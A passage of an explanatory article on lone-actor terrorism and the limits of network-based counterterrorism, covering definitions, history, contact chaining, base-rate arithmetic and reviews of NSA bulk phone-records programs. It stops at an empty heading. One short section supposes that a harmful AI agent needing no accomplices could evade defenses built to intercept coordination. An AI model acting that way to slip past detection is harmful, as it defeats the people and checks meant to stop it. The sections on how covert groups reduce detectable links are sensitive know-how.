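# Lone-actor terrorism and the limits of stopping attacks by mapping networks

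## Lone attackers and the intelligence systems built to find groups

Lone-actor terrorism is terrorism planned and carried out by one person without direction from a group. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Oslo and on the island of Utøya in July 2011, is the best-known modern case. Brenton Tarrant, who shot dead 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, named Breivik as an inspiration.

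Since September 11, 2001, Western states have put much of their counterterrorism effort into finding organizations by tracing contacts among their members. Attackers like these are hard to find this way because a person who takes orders from nobody has few contacts to trace. Researchers have studied how far this explains why lone attackers get through, and what does stop them, but their evidence is very uneven.

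### Who counts as a lone actor

There is no generally agreed definition of lone-actor terrorism. Craciunas and Muro (2025), in *Lone-Actor Terrorism in Europe*, use a typical one, in which the attacker acts alone and neither belongs to an organized group nor takes formal direction from one. Ebbrecht (2025), in *Lone-Actor Grievance-Fueled Violence*, calls the definition strictly operational. "Lone" describes the attack, so someone with many like-minded friends can still count as a lone actor.

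Borderline cases make lone-actor terrorism hard to define. In 2013 two men, Michael Adebolajo and Michael Adebowale, murdered an off-duty soldier in London. They belonged to no group and had no outside help, and Craciunas and Muro would count the murder as a lone-actor attack. Ramón Spaaij and Mark Hamm, who have written some of the standard work on the subject, would not. They argue that an attack by two or three people is no longer a lone one, and that counting it as one inflates the figures. Anis Amri, who drove a truck into a Berlin Christmas market in 2016 and killed 12 people, looked at first like a lone attacker, but investigators later found links to an Islamist cell and to a recruiter for Islamic State (IS). *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, a systematic review of 109 studies by Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder, still lists the Berlin attack among its opening examples of lone-actor incidents.

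Some typologies define the term more broadly still. Raffaello Pantucci's typology of Islamist attackers, as described by Kenyon and colleagues, has four types. A "Loner" acts in isolation and takes only a justification from extremist ideology. A "Lone Wolf" appears to act alone but is supported or controlled by other extremists. A "Lone Wolf Pack" is a small group that radicalizes itself without meeting any known militants, and a "Lone Attacker" carries out an attack alone under an organization's direction. These differences matter for detection because members of a pack have to talk to each other and a directed attacker has to hear from whoever is giving the directions, and somebody might intercept those communications. An attacker with no partners or handler has no such communications to intercept, which is a good reason to reserve the term "lone actor" for that person.

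Another approach is to rate attacks on scales instead of classifying each attacker as lone or not. Borum, Fein and Vossekuil proposed three scales in 2012: how alone the attacker was, how much direction the attacker received, and how clear the motive was. McBride, Strayer and colleagues (2025), in *Domestic Terrorism Offender-Level Database (DTOLD)*, applied the idea to 319 people who had carried out attacks in the United States between 2001 and 2020, giving each a composite score for affiliation with extremist groups. The scores did not bunch at the two ends, as they should have if lone and group attackers were two separate populations.

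Motive is just as hard to establish. Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, killed three children at a dance workshop in Southport, England, in July 2024. He owned an al-Qaeda training manual, which led to a terrorism charge, but he left no manifesto and gave no reason for the attack, and prosecutors labelled it a mass killing. In Bucharest in 2022, a man drove a car full of incendiary material into the gate of the Russian embassy and set himself on fire, after posting what looked like political messages online. Romanian prosecutors called it a suicide. A count of terrorist attacks based on official classifications will include neither case. Ebbrecht prefers a wider category, lone-actor grievance-fueled violence, which groups lone terrorists with school shooters and workplace attackers, arguing that similar social and psychological mechanisms lead to all of them.

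### From leaderless resistance to the "lone wolf"

Individuals were killing for political causes long before the practice had a name. Luigi Lucheni murdered the empress of Austria in 1898, and Gaetano Bresci murdered the king of Italy in 1900. The modern doctrine came from the American far right, largely in response to surveillance. By the early 1990s, informants had penetrated many white supremacist groups, and civil lawsuits had crippled others. Louis Beam, a Ku Klux Klan leader, argued in his essay "Leaderless Resistance" for doing without a central organization. Small cells would share a cause but have no common commander, so the authorities could not trace one cell to another.

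Tom Metzger, a former Klansman and founder of White Aryan Resistance, extended the idea to individuals acting alone. In the mid-1990s he published two essays on "lone wolves" online, and Alex Curtis, a younger associate in San Diego, spread the message through a website, a newspaper and telephone hotlines. According to the San Diego Police Department's *Operation Lone Wolf* (2001), followers of the theory were to act individually or in a small cell and were strongly discouraged from telling anyone.

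Curtis recruited four people and picked targets for them. The police and the FBI investigated all five with the methods they usually used against groups. They used physical and electronic surveillance to work out who belonged to the cell, looked for an informant, and tried to gather enough evidence for a wiretap. Curtis was arrested in 2000 (Times of San Diego, 2026) and later pleaded guilty. He had also corresponded with two brothers, Matthew and James Williams, before they murdered two gay men in northern California in 1999. The police account mentions letters and downloaded propaganda, but no order from Curtis.

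The investigation's name, Operation Lone Wolf, helped popularize the phrase. Many researchers now avoid the term because it implies a cunning and deadliness that few attackers have.

Jihadist organizations took up the method later, for similar reasons. Large plots became harder to carry out after the 2004 Madrid train bombings and the 2005 London transport bombings, and al-Qaeda began urging sympathizers to attack alone. IS repeated the call in the mid-2010s and reached far more people. According to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026*, the EU police agency's annual survey, al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was still writing guides for aspiring lone attackers in 2025, while IS avoided claiming attacks it had merely inspired. After the attack at Bondi Beach in Australia that December, IS mocked the West in an editorial for searching for the group's organization and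 leadership behind it.

Some attackers, though, act alone for reasons other than strategy. Breivik tried several far-right groups and online circles, fitted into none of them, and then founded an order in which he was the only member.

### What states built after 2001, and what else they have

The September 11 attacks took several years to plan and used 19 hijackers sent by a foreign organization with identifiable leaders. The United States shaped its response to that kind of enemy. *Adapting to the New Terrorism Landscape 25 Years After 9/11*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists the main parts of that response: new institutions such as the Department of Homeland Security and the National Counterterrorism Center, wider surveillance, watch lists, and the pursuit of terrorist leaders and operatives overseas. Much of the intelligence work amounts to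 network-based preemption, which means mapping who is in contact with whom to find people and act against them before they can attack.

This approach suits group plots because their members must find and vet one another, agree on a target, move money and travel. Each step can leave a record of a call, a transfer or a border crossing, and each new member is one more person who may boast, lose heart or already be working for the police. Nineteen people make 171 possible pairs, while one person makes none. Not every pair will be in touch, but contact between two members may expose both, and an analyst who has one name can use the links to look for the rest.

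Working alone also makes an attacker less capable. On January 1, 2025, Shamsud-Din Jabbar drove into a crowd on Bourbon Street in New Orleans and killed 14 people after pledging allegiance to IS. According to the CSIS essay, Jabbar's isolation and choice of weapon deprived the authorities of chances to discover the plan, but also made the attack far less destructive than an operation like September 11. The essay attributes the current dominance of lone actors largely to the success of the post-2001 apparatus against organizations, and Craciunas and Muro give a similar explanation for Europe. This is plausible, but the internet spread over the same years and gave individuals propaganda, guidance and an audience without their having to join anything. The essay names both causes, but their effects are hard to separate because they occurred over the same period.

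Three other defenses do not depend on the attacker belonging to a network. Target hardening makes an attack harder to carry out or less harmful, for example with barriers, guards or limits on dangerous materials. Tips are reports to the authorities from companies or from bystanders, who can be anyone in a position to notice warning signs, such as a relative, a shopkeeper or an online contact. Behavioral threat assessment begins once a person has come to notice. Assessors judge how close the person is to violence from their behavior, not from a demographic profile, and then manage the case. CSIS wants more use of tips and threat assessment because, it argues, most attackers show warning signs to somebody. Both fail against an attacker who shows no warning signs, while a barrier does not depend on anyone noticing the attacker beforehand.

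### How large the threat is now

Estimates of the lone-actor share of terrorism range from under 2 percent to over 90 percent, and much of that range comes from differences in what was counted. Spaaij attributed 1.8 percent of all terrorist incidents in 15 countries between 1968 and 2010 to lone actors. The Institute for Economics & Peace (2026), which publishes the Global Terrorism Index, puts the share at 93 percent of fatal attacks in the West since 2021. Spaaij's total includes nonfatal attacks by groups, which the institute's figure excludes. Lone attacks also became more common between the start of Spaaij's period and the institute's. Craciunas and Muro collected 56 of them in Europe from 2001 to 2021 and found a slow rise from 2009 and a sharper one from 2011. Their count also depended on how they grouped attacks, since they entered Peter Mangs's 15 attacks in Sweden in 2009 and 2010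 as two events.

EU member states reported 45 attacks to Europol for 2025, of which 22 were completed, 20 foiled and 3 failed. Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, or 55 percent, and caused at least five of the year's six deaths. Those five people died in the nine completed jihadist attacks, all by lone actors, eight using knives and one a car. Half of the completed attacks were left-wing and anarchist attacks in Italy and Greece, mainly against buildings and vehicles, and had no victims.

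Completed attacks are a skewed sample. Vision of Humanity, the institute's data site, reports that lone attackers in the West are three times more likely to succeed than groups of two or more. If that is right, their share of completed attacks must be larger than their share of plots. Europol says that most attacks and plots, counted together, involved lone actors or small, self-initiated cells, a category that includes the pairs and trios Spaaij and Hamm want to exclude.

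The security services describe a similar picture. *In Their Eyes*, a review by Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues (2026) for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, analyzed 41 official reports from 23 EU member states, most of them published in 2025. It found that the threat has persisted more than it has changed, though simple attacks that are difficult to detect play a growing part. Lone actors and small cells can mobilize quickly, using whatever is readily available, against unprotected targets, and their attacks are hardest to prevent through intelligence when the services have had little previous contact with the person. The review shows what officials worry about and does not measure how often such attacks happen. American officials share the concern, and a 2025 Department of Homeland Security assessment quoted by Good Morning America ranks lone offenders and small groups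 as the greatest threat of attack with "little to no warning".

Researchers disagree about whether lone attackers are deadlier than groups. Kenyon and colleagues cite work showing that lone attacks kill fewer people than group attacks do. CNA (2025), an American research organization, reports that lone actors are the deadliest terrorist threat in the United States, and McBride and colleagues, who work at CNA, found that attackers with weaker group ties were more lethal. The choice of cases probably explains part of the disagreement. McBride and colleagues left out Islamist attackers, and the people in their data with strong group ties include many environmental and animal rights extremists, who tend to attack industrial sites and laboratories.

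### A question about AI agents, and the kinds of evidence

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps, with little or no human direction. If defenders plan to stop harmful agents by intercepting their coordination with other agents or with people, an agent that needs no accomplices might give them as little to find as a lone attacker gives an intelligence service. The record of human lone attackers is relevant both to that possibility and to whether such an agent would also get past other kinds of defenses.

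The sources for that record can't simply be combined, because each leaves out different cases. A review of a surveillance program covers the investigations the program contributed to and has much less information about attackers the program never picked up. Offender databases cover people who attacked or tried to, so they can show how many revealed their intentions beforehand, but not how many other people say the same things and never hurt anyone. They also leave out attackers who were never identified. McBride and colleagues could find no identified perpetrator for 237 of the 599 attacks in their study period, and some of those missing attackers may have told nobody about their plans.

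Plot records have the opposite gap, since they include a foiled plot only if somebody found it. Surveys ask people what they would do about a friend or relative who worried them, but people may act differently in practice. An official inquiry can reconstruct a single failure almost hour by hour, but investigators already know which of the many warnings mattered. Tests of assessment tools need people to assess, so they leave out anyone who never came to notice. A study that compares a street before and after barriers went up may miss an attacker who chose a different street.

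Reported attacks in the EU fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, while arrests for terrorist offences rose from 449 to 486. Europol suggests that effective policing may be the reason, but adds that the seriousness of the threat cannot be judged from these numbers alone. Arrests could rise because policing improved or because more people were preparing attacks.

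## What a map of contacts can and cannot show

Each point on a network map stands for a person, a phone number or an account, and each line, or link, stands for a contact between two of them, such as a call, a money transfer or a shared address. The map can include only contacts that somebody recorded. It also needs a starting point, since a map of every contact in a country would include everyone without singling anyone out.

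### Contact chaining

Contact chaining usually starts with a suspect's phone number. An analyst collects every number that has been in contact with it, then the contacts of those numbers, and sometimes the contacts of those contacts. Analysts call each round a hop. If every number has 75 contacts and no two lists overlap, the first hop brings in 75 numbers, the second 75 × 75 = 5,625, and the third 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875. Hardly anyone at the third hop will have heard of the suspect.

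In real networks, friends tend to know each other, so their contact lists overlap and the total shrinks. But some phone numbers, such as a busy company switchboard, have far more than 75 contacts, and a chain that passes through one of them picks up thousands of strangers. This second effect can be much larger than the first. PCLOB, the board that oversees privacy in US counterterrorism programs, reported that 14 court orders under a two-hop phone-records program produced records on more than 19 million numbers in 2018, or about 1.4 million per order.

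An analyst therefore has to discard most of what chaining collects, for instance by keeping only the numbers that turn up near two separate suspects. The journal article *The Use of Structures in Communication Networks to Track Membership in Terrorist Groups* warns that very tight selection rules may leave real terrorists undetected. In the first stage it describes, analysts start with a few known or suspected terrorists and build outward from their past and present contacts. An attacker with no close tie to any of these initial suspects either never appears on the map or appears only at a distant hop, along with hundreds of thousands of other people.

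### The map of the September 11 hijackers

In *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells* (2002), Valdis Krebs drew a well-known map of the ties among the 19 September 11 hijackers. Krebs, a consultant who normally mapped working relationships inside companies, took his data from newspaper reports in the weeks after the attacks. He gave the strongest links to men who had lived, studied or trained together, weaker links to those who had traveled together or attended the same meetings, and the weakest to those who shared only a single transaction or an occasional meeting.

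The network was surprisingly sparse. Only 27 of the 171 possible pairs (16 percent) had ties of trust from living or learning together. Hijackers were 4.75 links apart on average, a long way in a group of 19, and many men on the same flight were more than two links apart. A few meetings, including one in Las Vegas, added six temporary links and cut the average to 2.79. These links were inactive between meetings. Krebs concluded that covert groups give up efficiency for secrecy, but must sometimes become active to get anything done, and are probably easiest to discover then.

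A map like this is good at showing who matters in a group. When Krebs added accomplices who did not board the planes, the network grew to 37 people. Mohamed Atta, whom investigators already regarded as the ringleader, had direct ties to 15 of the other 36, more than anyone else. Krebs warned against reading too much into the ranking, because one newly discovered conspirator could change it. Another hijacker, Nawaf al-Hazmi, already ranked above Atta on a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. The network's boundary is also partly a choice, and a version of the data in the online catalogue Netzschleuder (2020) has 62 people.

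Krebs started with the hijackers' names, which nobody looking for the plot in advance would have had. Krebs thinks mapping a network is fairly easy after the event, for a prosecution, and much harder beforehand.

In this case, though, the authorities did have two of the names. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) recounts the events from the report of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks. Surveillance in January 2000 had placed al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar at a terrorist planning meeting in Kuala Lumpur. In March the CIA learned that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not tell the FBI. The FBI began looking for al-Mihdhar only in late August 2001, and it gave the job to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.

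The two men were not hiding, and al-Hazmi was listed in the San Diego phone book. The shared addresses, hotel room and payment card that Jonas and Harper list link him directly to six other hijackers, although some of those records may date from shortly before the attacks. The commission thought that detaining the two men might have derailed the plot. Contact mapping could probably have helped here, because investigators had names to start from and there was a group to find. With a lone attacker, investigators may have no name to start from, and even if they get one, mapping the attacker's contacts leads to relatives, colleagues and other ordinary contacts.

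### Why the size of the group matters

A made-up example shows how much easier a large group is to detect. Suppose that everyone in a group of n people is in touch with everyone else, that the authorities have a 5 percent chance of intercepting each link, and that one interception is enough to expose the plot. The group has n(n − 1)/2 links and stays hidden only if all of them do, so the chance of exposure is:

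1 − 0.95^(n(n − 1)/2)

Eight people have 28 links, which gives a 76 percent chance of exposure. Four people have six links and a 26 percent chance. With two people the chance is 5 percent, and with one person it is zero.

The assumptions behind these figures favor the authorities. The table shows how the chance of exposure changes under two less favorable assumptions.

| People in the plot | Everyone in touch with everyone | Everyone in touch only with a coordinator | Authorities watch people, not separate links |
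|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76% | 30% | 19% |
| 4 | 26% | 14% | 10% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Plotters rarely all talk to each other. If the September 11 hijackers had used all 171 possible links, their chance of exposure under the formula would have been above 99.9 percent. With the 27 links that Krebs found, it is 75 percent, about the same as for eight people who all talk to each other. A group can reduce its links further by communicating only through one coordinator, which leaves eight people with seven links.

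*A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes models of which arrangement best suits a covert group. They score each arrangement by multiplying its secrecy by how well information flows through it. Secrecy means the average share of the group that stays hidden after the authorities identify one member. Suppose they identify one of eight people and can trace all of that person's links. If everyone is in touch with everyone, the whole group is exposed. In a star, where seven people deal only with a coordinator, six people stay hidden unless the person identified is the coordinator, which has a one in eight chance. In these models, the star scores highest when links are very likely to give people away, and all-to-all contact scores highest when they are not.

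The formula also assumes that each link is detected independently. *Terrorist Network* (2013), a paper on models of the same family, makes the same assumption, with one detection probability for every link. But surveillance often targets a person, and tapping one phone may reveal all of that person's links. Suppose the authorities watch each plotter with the same small probability, set so that any single link still has a 5 percent chance of being detected. The chance of exposing a group of n people is then 1 − 0.95^(n/2), or only 19 percent for eight people. Adding members still raises the risk, but much more slowly than the original formula implies.

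Some links leave no record, such as when two brothers plan an attack at their kitchen table. If half of the 28 links in the group of eight leave no record, the 76 percent in the first column falls to 51. The chance of detection also varies over time. Detection works best on groups with a lot of contact, according to *Network Detection Theory and Performance* (2013), and a covert group may be in contact only in short bursts. Even when a message is intercepted, someone still has to understand it.

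None of these changes affects the bottom row, since a person or an AI agent with no accomplices has no links to intercept. A lone attacker who writes to a known extremist can still turn up on a map of that extremist's contacts, but so will many people who never attack anyone, and the map does not show which of them is planning an attack.

More sophisticated methods have the same limitation. *Node discovery in a networked organization* (2008) presents a way to infer that a group has a member who never appears in surveillance logs. The method looks for anomalies that the hidden person's influence causes in the other members' recorded communications, so it cannot detect a lone attacker, who influences no such group.

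### The traces a lone attacker leaves

Lone attackers still leave traces when they buy things, search the internet and talk to other people. These traces are weaker evidence than a link to a known terrorist because so many harmless people leave them too. It is lawful to hire a van, buy a kitchen knife, read about past attacks and rant about the government.

A trace is more useful the more common it is among attackers than among everyone else. Suppose that every attacker hires a van in the month before an attack, and that one adult in a hundred hires a van in any given month. Someone who hires a van is then about a hundred times more likely than the average adult to be planning an attack. But if only one adult in a million is planning one, that is still only about one van hirer in 10,000. A specific threat is much stronger evidence, but someone has to hear it and report it.

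*Declaration of Marc Sageman in Opposition to Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2015) describes one attempt to find better indicators. Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist and former CIA officer, was giving evidence for people challenging the US government over its No Fly List. In an exploratory study for the US Air Force, he compared more than 300 people who had carried out political violence in France and England between 1994 and 2006 with peers whom others had suspected of turning violent but who never did. Only behavior in the last day or two before an attack, such as acquiring explosives, reliably separated the two groups.

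That was a hard test, because suspects who never attack probably resemble attackers much more than the average person does. An indicator that fails to separate the two groups may still be of some use in a general population. But investigators spend much of their time on suspects, so this is the comparison they need.

### The base-rate problem

Even a very accurate indicator would flag far more innocent people than attackers if applied to the whole population, because attackers are so rare. If 50 of a country's 50 million adults were planning an attack, the base rate, meaning how common attackers are before anyone is tested, would be one in a million. A very accurate test might flag 99 percent of those attackers and clear 99 percent of everyone else.

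The test flags 49 or 50 of the 50 attackers. It also flags 1 percent of the other 49,999,950 adults, which is about 500,000 people. Each person flagged has about a one in 10,000 chance of being an attacker. For even half of those flagged to be attackers, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in a million.

Sageman put a similar calculation before the court and added that 99 percent accuracy is practically unheard of in the social sciences. The real base rate may also be lower than one in a million. Sageman counted 120 incidents in the Global Terrorism Database, treated each as one terrorist, and estimated one terrorist per 27.5 million Americans per year. He thought even this rate was too high because the database includes FBI sting operations. It should be slightly lower still, because the calculation used ten years but the search covered eleven, from the start of 2004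 to the end of 2014. At the estimated rate, a country of 50 million would have about two attackers a year, and the test would still produce some 500,000 false alarms.

A list like this has some value, because it excludes 99 percent of the population and misses almost none of the attackers. But to use it, a police force would have to investigate half a million people, which would take officers away from better leads.

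### The argument over predictive data mining

After 2001 the US government considered searching large databases for signs of terrorism. Jeff Jonas, a chief scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that this would not work. They objected to predictive data mining, in which a computer looks for statistical patterns in the records of people nobody suspects yet. They had no objection to starting with a suspect and following the links, which they called "pulling the strings".

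Besides the problem of false alarms, they argued that there was no pattern to look for. Credit card companies can train fraud detectors on thousands of known frauds a year, whereas terrorist attacks are few and differ from one another. Searching for anything unusual would not solve this, because most people are unusual in some way and a terrorist can take care to behave normally. Schneier had made a related point in *Data Mining for Terrorists* (2006). Credit card companies can tolerate a great many false alarms because each one leads only to a phone call from the company.

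JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, later reached a similar view. According to the Cato Institute, JASON found that nobody can validate a predictive model of rare events that have not yet occurred. Machine learning has improved greatly since then and may help with weak signals, but there are still few attacks to train models on.

Shortly after September 11, Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, searched its records for people who might have ties to terrorists, using ethnicity and religion among the criteria. He eventually produced a list of 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. Jonas and Harper considered this a failure because more than 99 percent of the names were wrong, even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how. But a person on the list was about 65,000 times as likely to be a hijacker as someone picked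 at random from the population of nearly 300 million. The strongest objection is that Asher was searching with hindsight. A search built around the last attackers may do much worse at finding the next ones, and would be little use against someone like Breivik.

Kim Taipale, who ran a research center on technology and security policy, gave the best reply to Jonas and Harper in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). He told a Senate committee that they had attacked a crude system that no competent agency would build, one that runs a single test on everybody. A real system, he said, would start with a higher-risk population, combine several signals, and apply slower and more intrusive checks only to the people who remained. It could also rank people instead of sorting them into terrorists and non-terrorists. Because there are few past attacks to learn from, it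 could be trained to spot more common activities that come before an attack, such as identity theft, recruiting or acquiring weapons.

The arithmetic of combining signals supports Taipale, at least in theory. In the country of 50 million, a second test that is 99 percent accurate cuts the 500,000 false alarms to 5,000, and a third cuts them to 50, while about 49 of the 50 attackers remain on the list. With more realistic tests that are 90 percent accurate both ways, it takes six tests to cut the false alarms to 50, and only about 27 of the attackers remain on the list.

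Multiplying the tests' false-positive rates works only if their errors are independent, and for ordinary behavior they often aren't. A keen hunter buys ammunition, reads about rifles and watches videos about them, so one hobby produces three signals that look separate. Each extra test then removes far fewer innocent people than multiplying the rates would suggest.

Part of the technical support for Taipale's view came from Jensen, Rattigan and Blau, who argued in *Information Awareness* (2003) that most critics had relied on simplistic assumptions about data and system design. They simulated a more realistic system and found that it could be substantially more accurate and intrude less on privacy. This is evidence that the design can work if the world resembles the simulation, but it can't show how well the design would find real attackers.

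Lone attackers pose a bigger difficulty, because much of the improvement Taipale describes comes from links between people. In the example given to the committee, sharing a frequent-flyer account means little until one of the people sharing it is connected to a suspected terrorist. When an early test wrongly clears someone, the system can still find that person by following links from plotters it has already identified. Taipale says the method looks most promising where group ties are strong, and that attacks large enough to threaten national security generally still need some organization. A lone attacker may acquire weapons, but has no one to recruit and no accomplice whose links could lead to the attacker.

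To the objection that terrorists can behave normally, Taipale replied that avoiding detection can itself be conspicuous. During operations against the IRA, British forces who set up a roadblock would often watch the side roads to see who turned off. Watching for evasion helps against someone who has something to avoid, but not against someone whose only preparation is an ordinary purchase.

Ranking people whom somebody has already reported is more promising, and the two sides disagreed less about this than they seemed to. Taipale quoted a 2006 blog post in which Jonas had called data mining quite useful for deciding whom to look at first when a government has too many people to investigate. Suppose the police have reports on 10,000 people, of whom 10 will attack unless someone intervenes. A test that is only 90 percent accurate both ways flags nine of the ten and 999 others, so about one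 flagged person in 112 is a future attacker, compared with one in 10,000 for a 99 percent test on the whole population. Most of the improvement comes from the reports, which had already raised the base rate from one in a million to one in a thousand. Behavioral threat assessment also starts with people who have been reported, so it has the same advantage.

The two sides argued largely from models and hindsight because there was little public evidence from working programs. In written answers to the Senate a week after Taipale's testimony, Harper (2007) said that secrecy made it hard to tell which government programs used data mining, let alone whether it worked.

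## Program reviews: what bulk phone records caught

Some of this secrecy ended in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about its surveillance. One of the programs they revealed collected records of most Americans' phone calls. The government's legal basis for it was Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the FBI to demand business records relevant to an investigation. The program did little except contact chaining on a national scale, so the reviews that followed are the best public test of that method.

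### How a search worked

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) gives the fullest description of the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The board's five members read classified files and watched the NSA demonstrate the system. The NSA began collecting the records in late 2001 on the president's authority, and from May 2006 it had the approval of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Under the court's orders, phone companies handed over new records every day. These showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years.

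Analysts could search the records only by starting from a "seed", usually a phone number. One of 22 designated officials first had to find reasonable grounds to suspect that the seed was associated with a terrorist organization named in the court's orders. The software returned numbers up to three hops from the seed and blocked searches beyond that. Technicians could remove high-volume numbers beforehand, which kept some of the busiest switchboards from flooding the results. The NSA told the board that it ran no searches for suspicious patterns. Although the agency had collected a whole country's records, its analysts used them for what Jonas and Harper call "pulling strings".

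A lone attacker's calls would have been in the database with everyone else's, but a search could reach them only from a seed number within three hops of the attacker's.

Starting from the attacker's own number was difficult too. Even if a neighbor had reported someone for planning an attack, that person's number qualified as a seed only if evidence linked it to one of the listed organizations. For an American, that evidence could not consist solely of protected activities such as political speech or worship. Someone planning an attack for no organization did not fit the rule, however strong the suspicion. The FBI could get that person's phone records with an ordinary subpoena, but by then it would already have identified the suspect.

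### Twelve success stories

Bergen, Sterman and colleagues (2014), in *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, collected the claims officials made after the leak. President Obama said the information had averted at least 50 threats. Mike Rogers, who chaired the House intelligence committee, said NSA programs had "stopped and thwarted terrorist attacks" 54 times. The intelligence agencies had compiled a list of 54 events, but it also covered Section 702, a separate program that collects the communications of foreigners abroad. Only 12 of the 54 involved Section 215, and in those the agencies claimed only that it had "contributed to a success story".

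The board examined what the bulk phone records had contributed to each of the 12 cases, and whether investigators could have got the same result by requesting the records of particular numbers. They could make such requests with a subpoena or a national security letter, an FBI demand that needs no judge's approval.

The board did not expect the program to have stopped an attack single-handedly. It distinguished seven kinds of success, and one case could count under several. In seven cases the records added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots, and in five they helped to rule out an American connection to a foreign plot. In four, the NSA quickly passed on numbers to help the FBI decide which leads were urgent. In one case the records arguably identified a new suspect. The board found no case in which they had revealed that a known suspect was in the United States, uncovered a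 plot or directly helped to disrupt one. It also found no threat to the United States where the program had "made a concrete difference in the outcome" of an investigation.

The best-known case was a plot to bomb the New York subway. In September 2009 the NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States emailed the courier with urgent questions about explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi and followed him from Colorado to New York. Zazi discovered the surveillance and gave up the plan. The bulk records supplied a new phone number for one accomplice, Adis Medunjanin, but the FBI already knew about him and didn't arrest him until four months later, so the database's near-instant results saved no useful time.

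An early-stage plot against the New York Stock Exchange came to light after the NSA found that an extremist it was watching in Yemen was in contact with someone in Kansas City. In that investigation, and in the case of David Headley, who helped plan the 2008 Mumbai attacks, the bulk phone records only repeated what the FBI had found by other means.

Network-based preemption worked rather well against Zazi and the stock exchange plotters. Investigators watched a known extremist, saw who got in touch and followed the link. Collecting everyone else's phone records added almost nothing. But if Zazi had not written to the courier, investigators would have had no such link to follow.

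### The Moalin case and the end of the program

In October 2013 a senator asked Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, how often terrorist activity would have continued without Section 215. Alexander deferred to a deputy, who had named one case.

One case involved Basaaly Moalin, a taxi driver in San Diego. In 2007 the NSA was tracking a Somali phone number associated with the militant group al-Shabaab, and found an indirect link to a number in San Diego. The FBI traced that number to Moalin, whom it had investigated years earlier without finding enough to continue. It reopened the case and tapped the phone. In 2013 a jury convicted Moalin and three others of supporting al-Shabaab, though nobody had accused them of planning an attack. The prosecution set out to prove that they had sent $10,900, according to the Ninth Circuit's appeals ruling, *United States v. Moalin* (2020).

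Even this success is disputed. Sean Joyce, then deputy director of the FBI, told Congress that the bureau could not have reopened the investigation without the NSA's tip. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board thought the FBI might well have found Moalin anyway, since the San Diego number had already come up in other open investigations. It also doubted that finding the link required bulk collection, because the NSA had started from one known Somali number. Bergen and colleagues note that the FBI waited two months after the tip before tapping Moalin's phone, so speed can hardly have been essential.

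The appeals judges read the classified wiretap applications and found that the phone records had not been necessary to justify the wiretap. They concluded that if officials had given a different impression in public, the classified record did not support that impression. Joyce could still be partly right, because a tip can persuade an agent to look again at an old suspect even if the warrant then rests on other evidence.

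The judges also held that the bulk collection had broken the surveillance law, though they upheld the convictions. Congress had already stopped the bulk collection in 2015. The board had recommended ending it a year earlier, with two of the five members dissenting. Under the replacement program, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain those within two hops of an approved number. The NSA shut down the replacement in 2019.

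### How 225 investigations began

The board had started from the government's own list of successes, but Bergen and colleagues at the think tank New America started from terrorism cases and asked how often the NSA had played a part. Their database covered 225 people recruited or inspired by al-Qaeda or a similar group, nearly all of them charged in the United States after September 11. The researchers used court records and news reports to work out what had set off each investigation.

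| What set off the investigation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear from public records | 62 | 27.6% |
| Tip from family or local community | 40 | 17.8% |
| Informant | 36 | 16.0% |
| Report of suspicious activity by someone else | 19 | 8.4% |
| Other intelligence, for example from the CIA or FBI | 18 | 8.0% |
| Routine law enforcement | 12 | 5.3% |
| Nothing before a violent incident | 12 | 5.3% |
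| NSA surveillance of foreigners abroad (Section 702) | 10 | 4.4% |
| Suspect publicized their own extremism | 9 | 4.0% |
| NSA bulk phone records (Section 215) | 4 | 1.8% |
| NSA surveillance under an unknown authority | 3 | 1.3% |

The four people in the Section 215 row are Moalin and his three codefendants, so that row is a single case. NSA surveillance of all kinds accounts for 17 people, and the two kinds of tip account for 59. The 62 unclear cases could change these proportions considerably. Informants were involved in 23 of them but may have joined after the investigations began.

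In *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*, the legal commentator Wittes (2014) called the study "fatally flawed". The NSA gathers foreign intelligence, and its ideal operation might break up something overseas without leading to an American trial. When it gives the FBI a lead, prosecutors usually present the evidence the FBI gathered afterwards, which hides the NSA's part. Wittes also objected to counting only how investigations began. After the Boston Marathon bombing, for example, it would have been useful to check the bombers' phone numbers for accomplices abroad. Of the 105 incidents in the database, 24 happened before 2006, when the program first operated under Section 215.

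These are good objections to the study's figure for Section 702, which deals with foreigners. They weaken its finding about Section 215 less, because one purpose of that program was to find terrorists inside the United States and, as Wittes acknowledged, the NSA was already collecting phone records before 2006. The board's review also avoids two of the problems, because its members saw classified files and gave credit for help at any stage of an investigation. A White House panel similarly concluded in December 2013 that information from Section 215 had not been essential to preventing attacks. One panel member, the law professor Geoffrey Stone, called the difference between Section 702 and Section 215 "night and day".

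### The case for bulk collection

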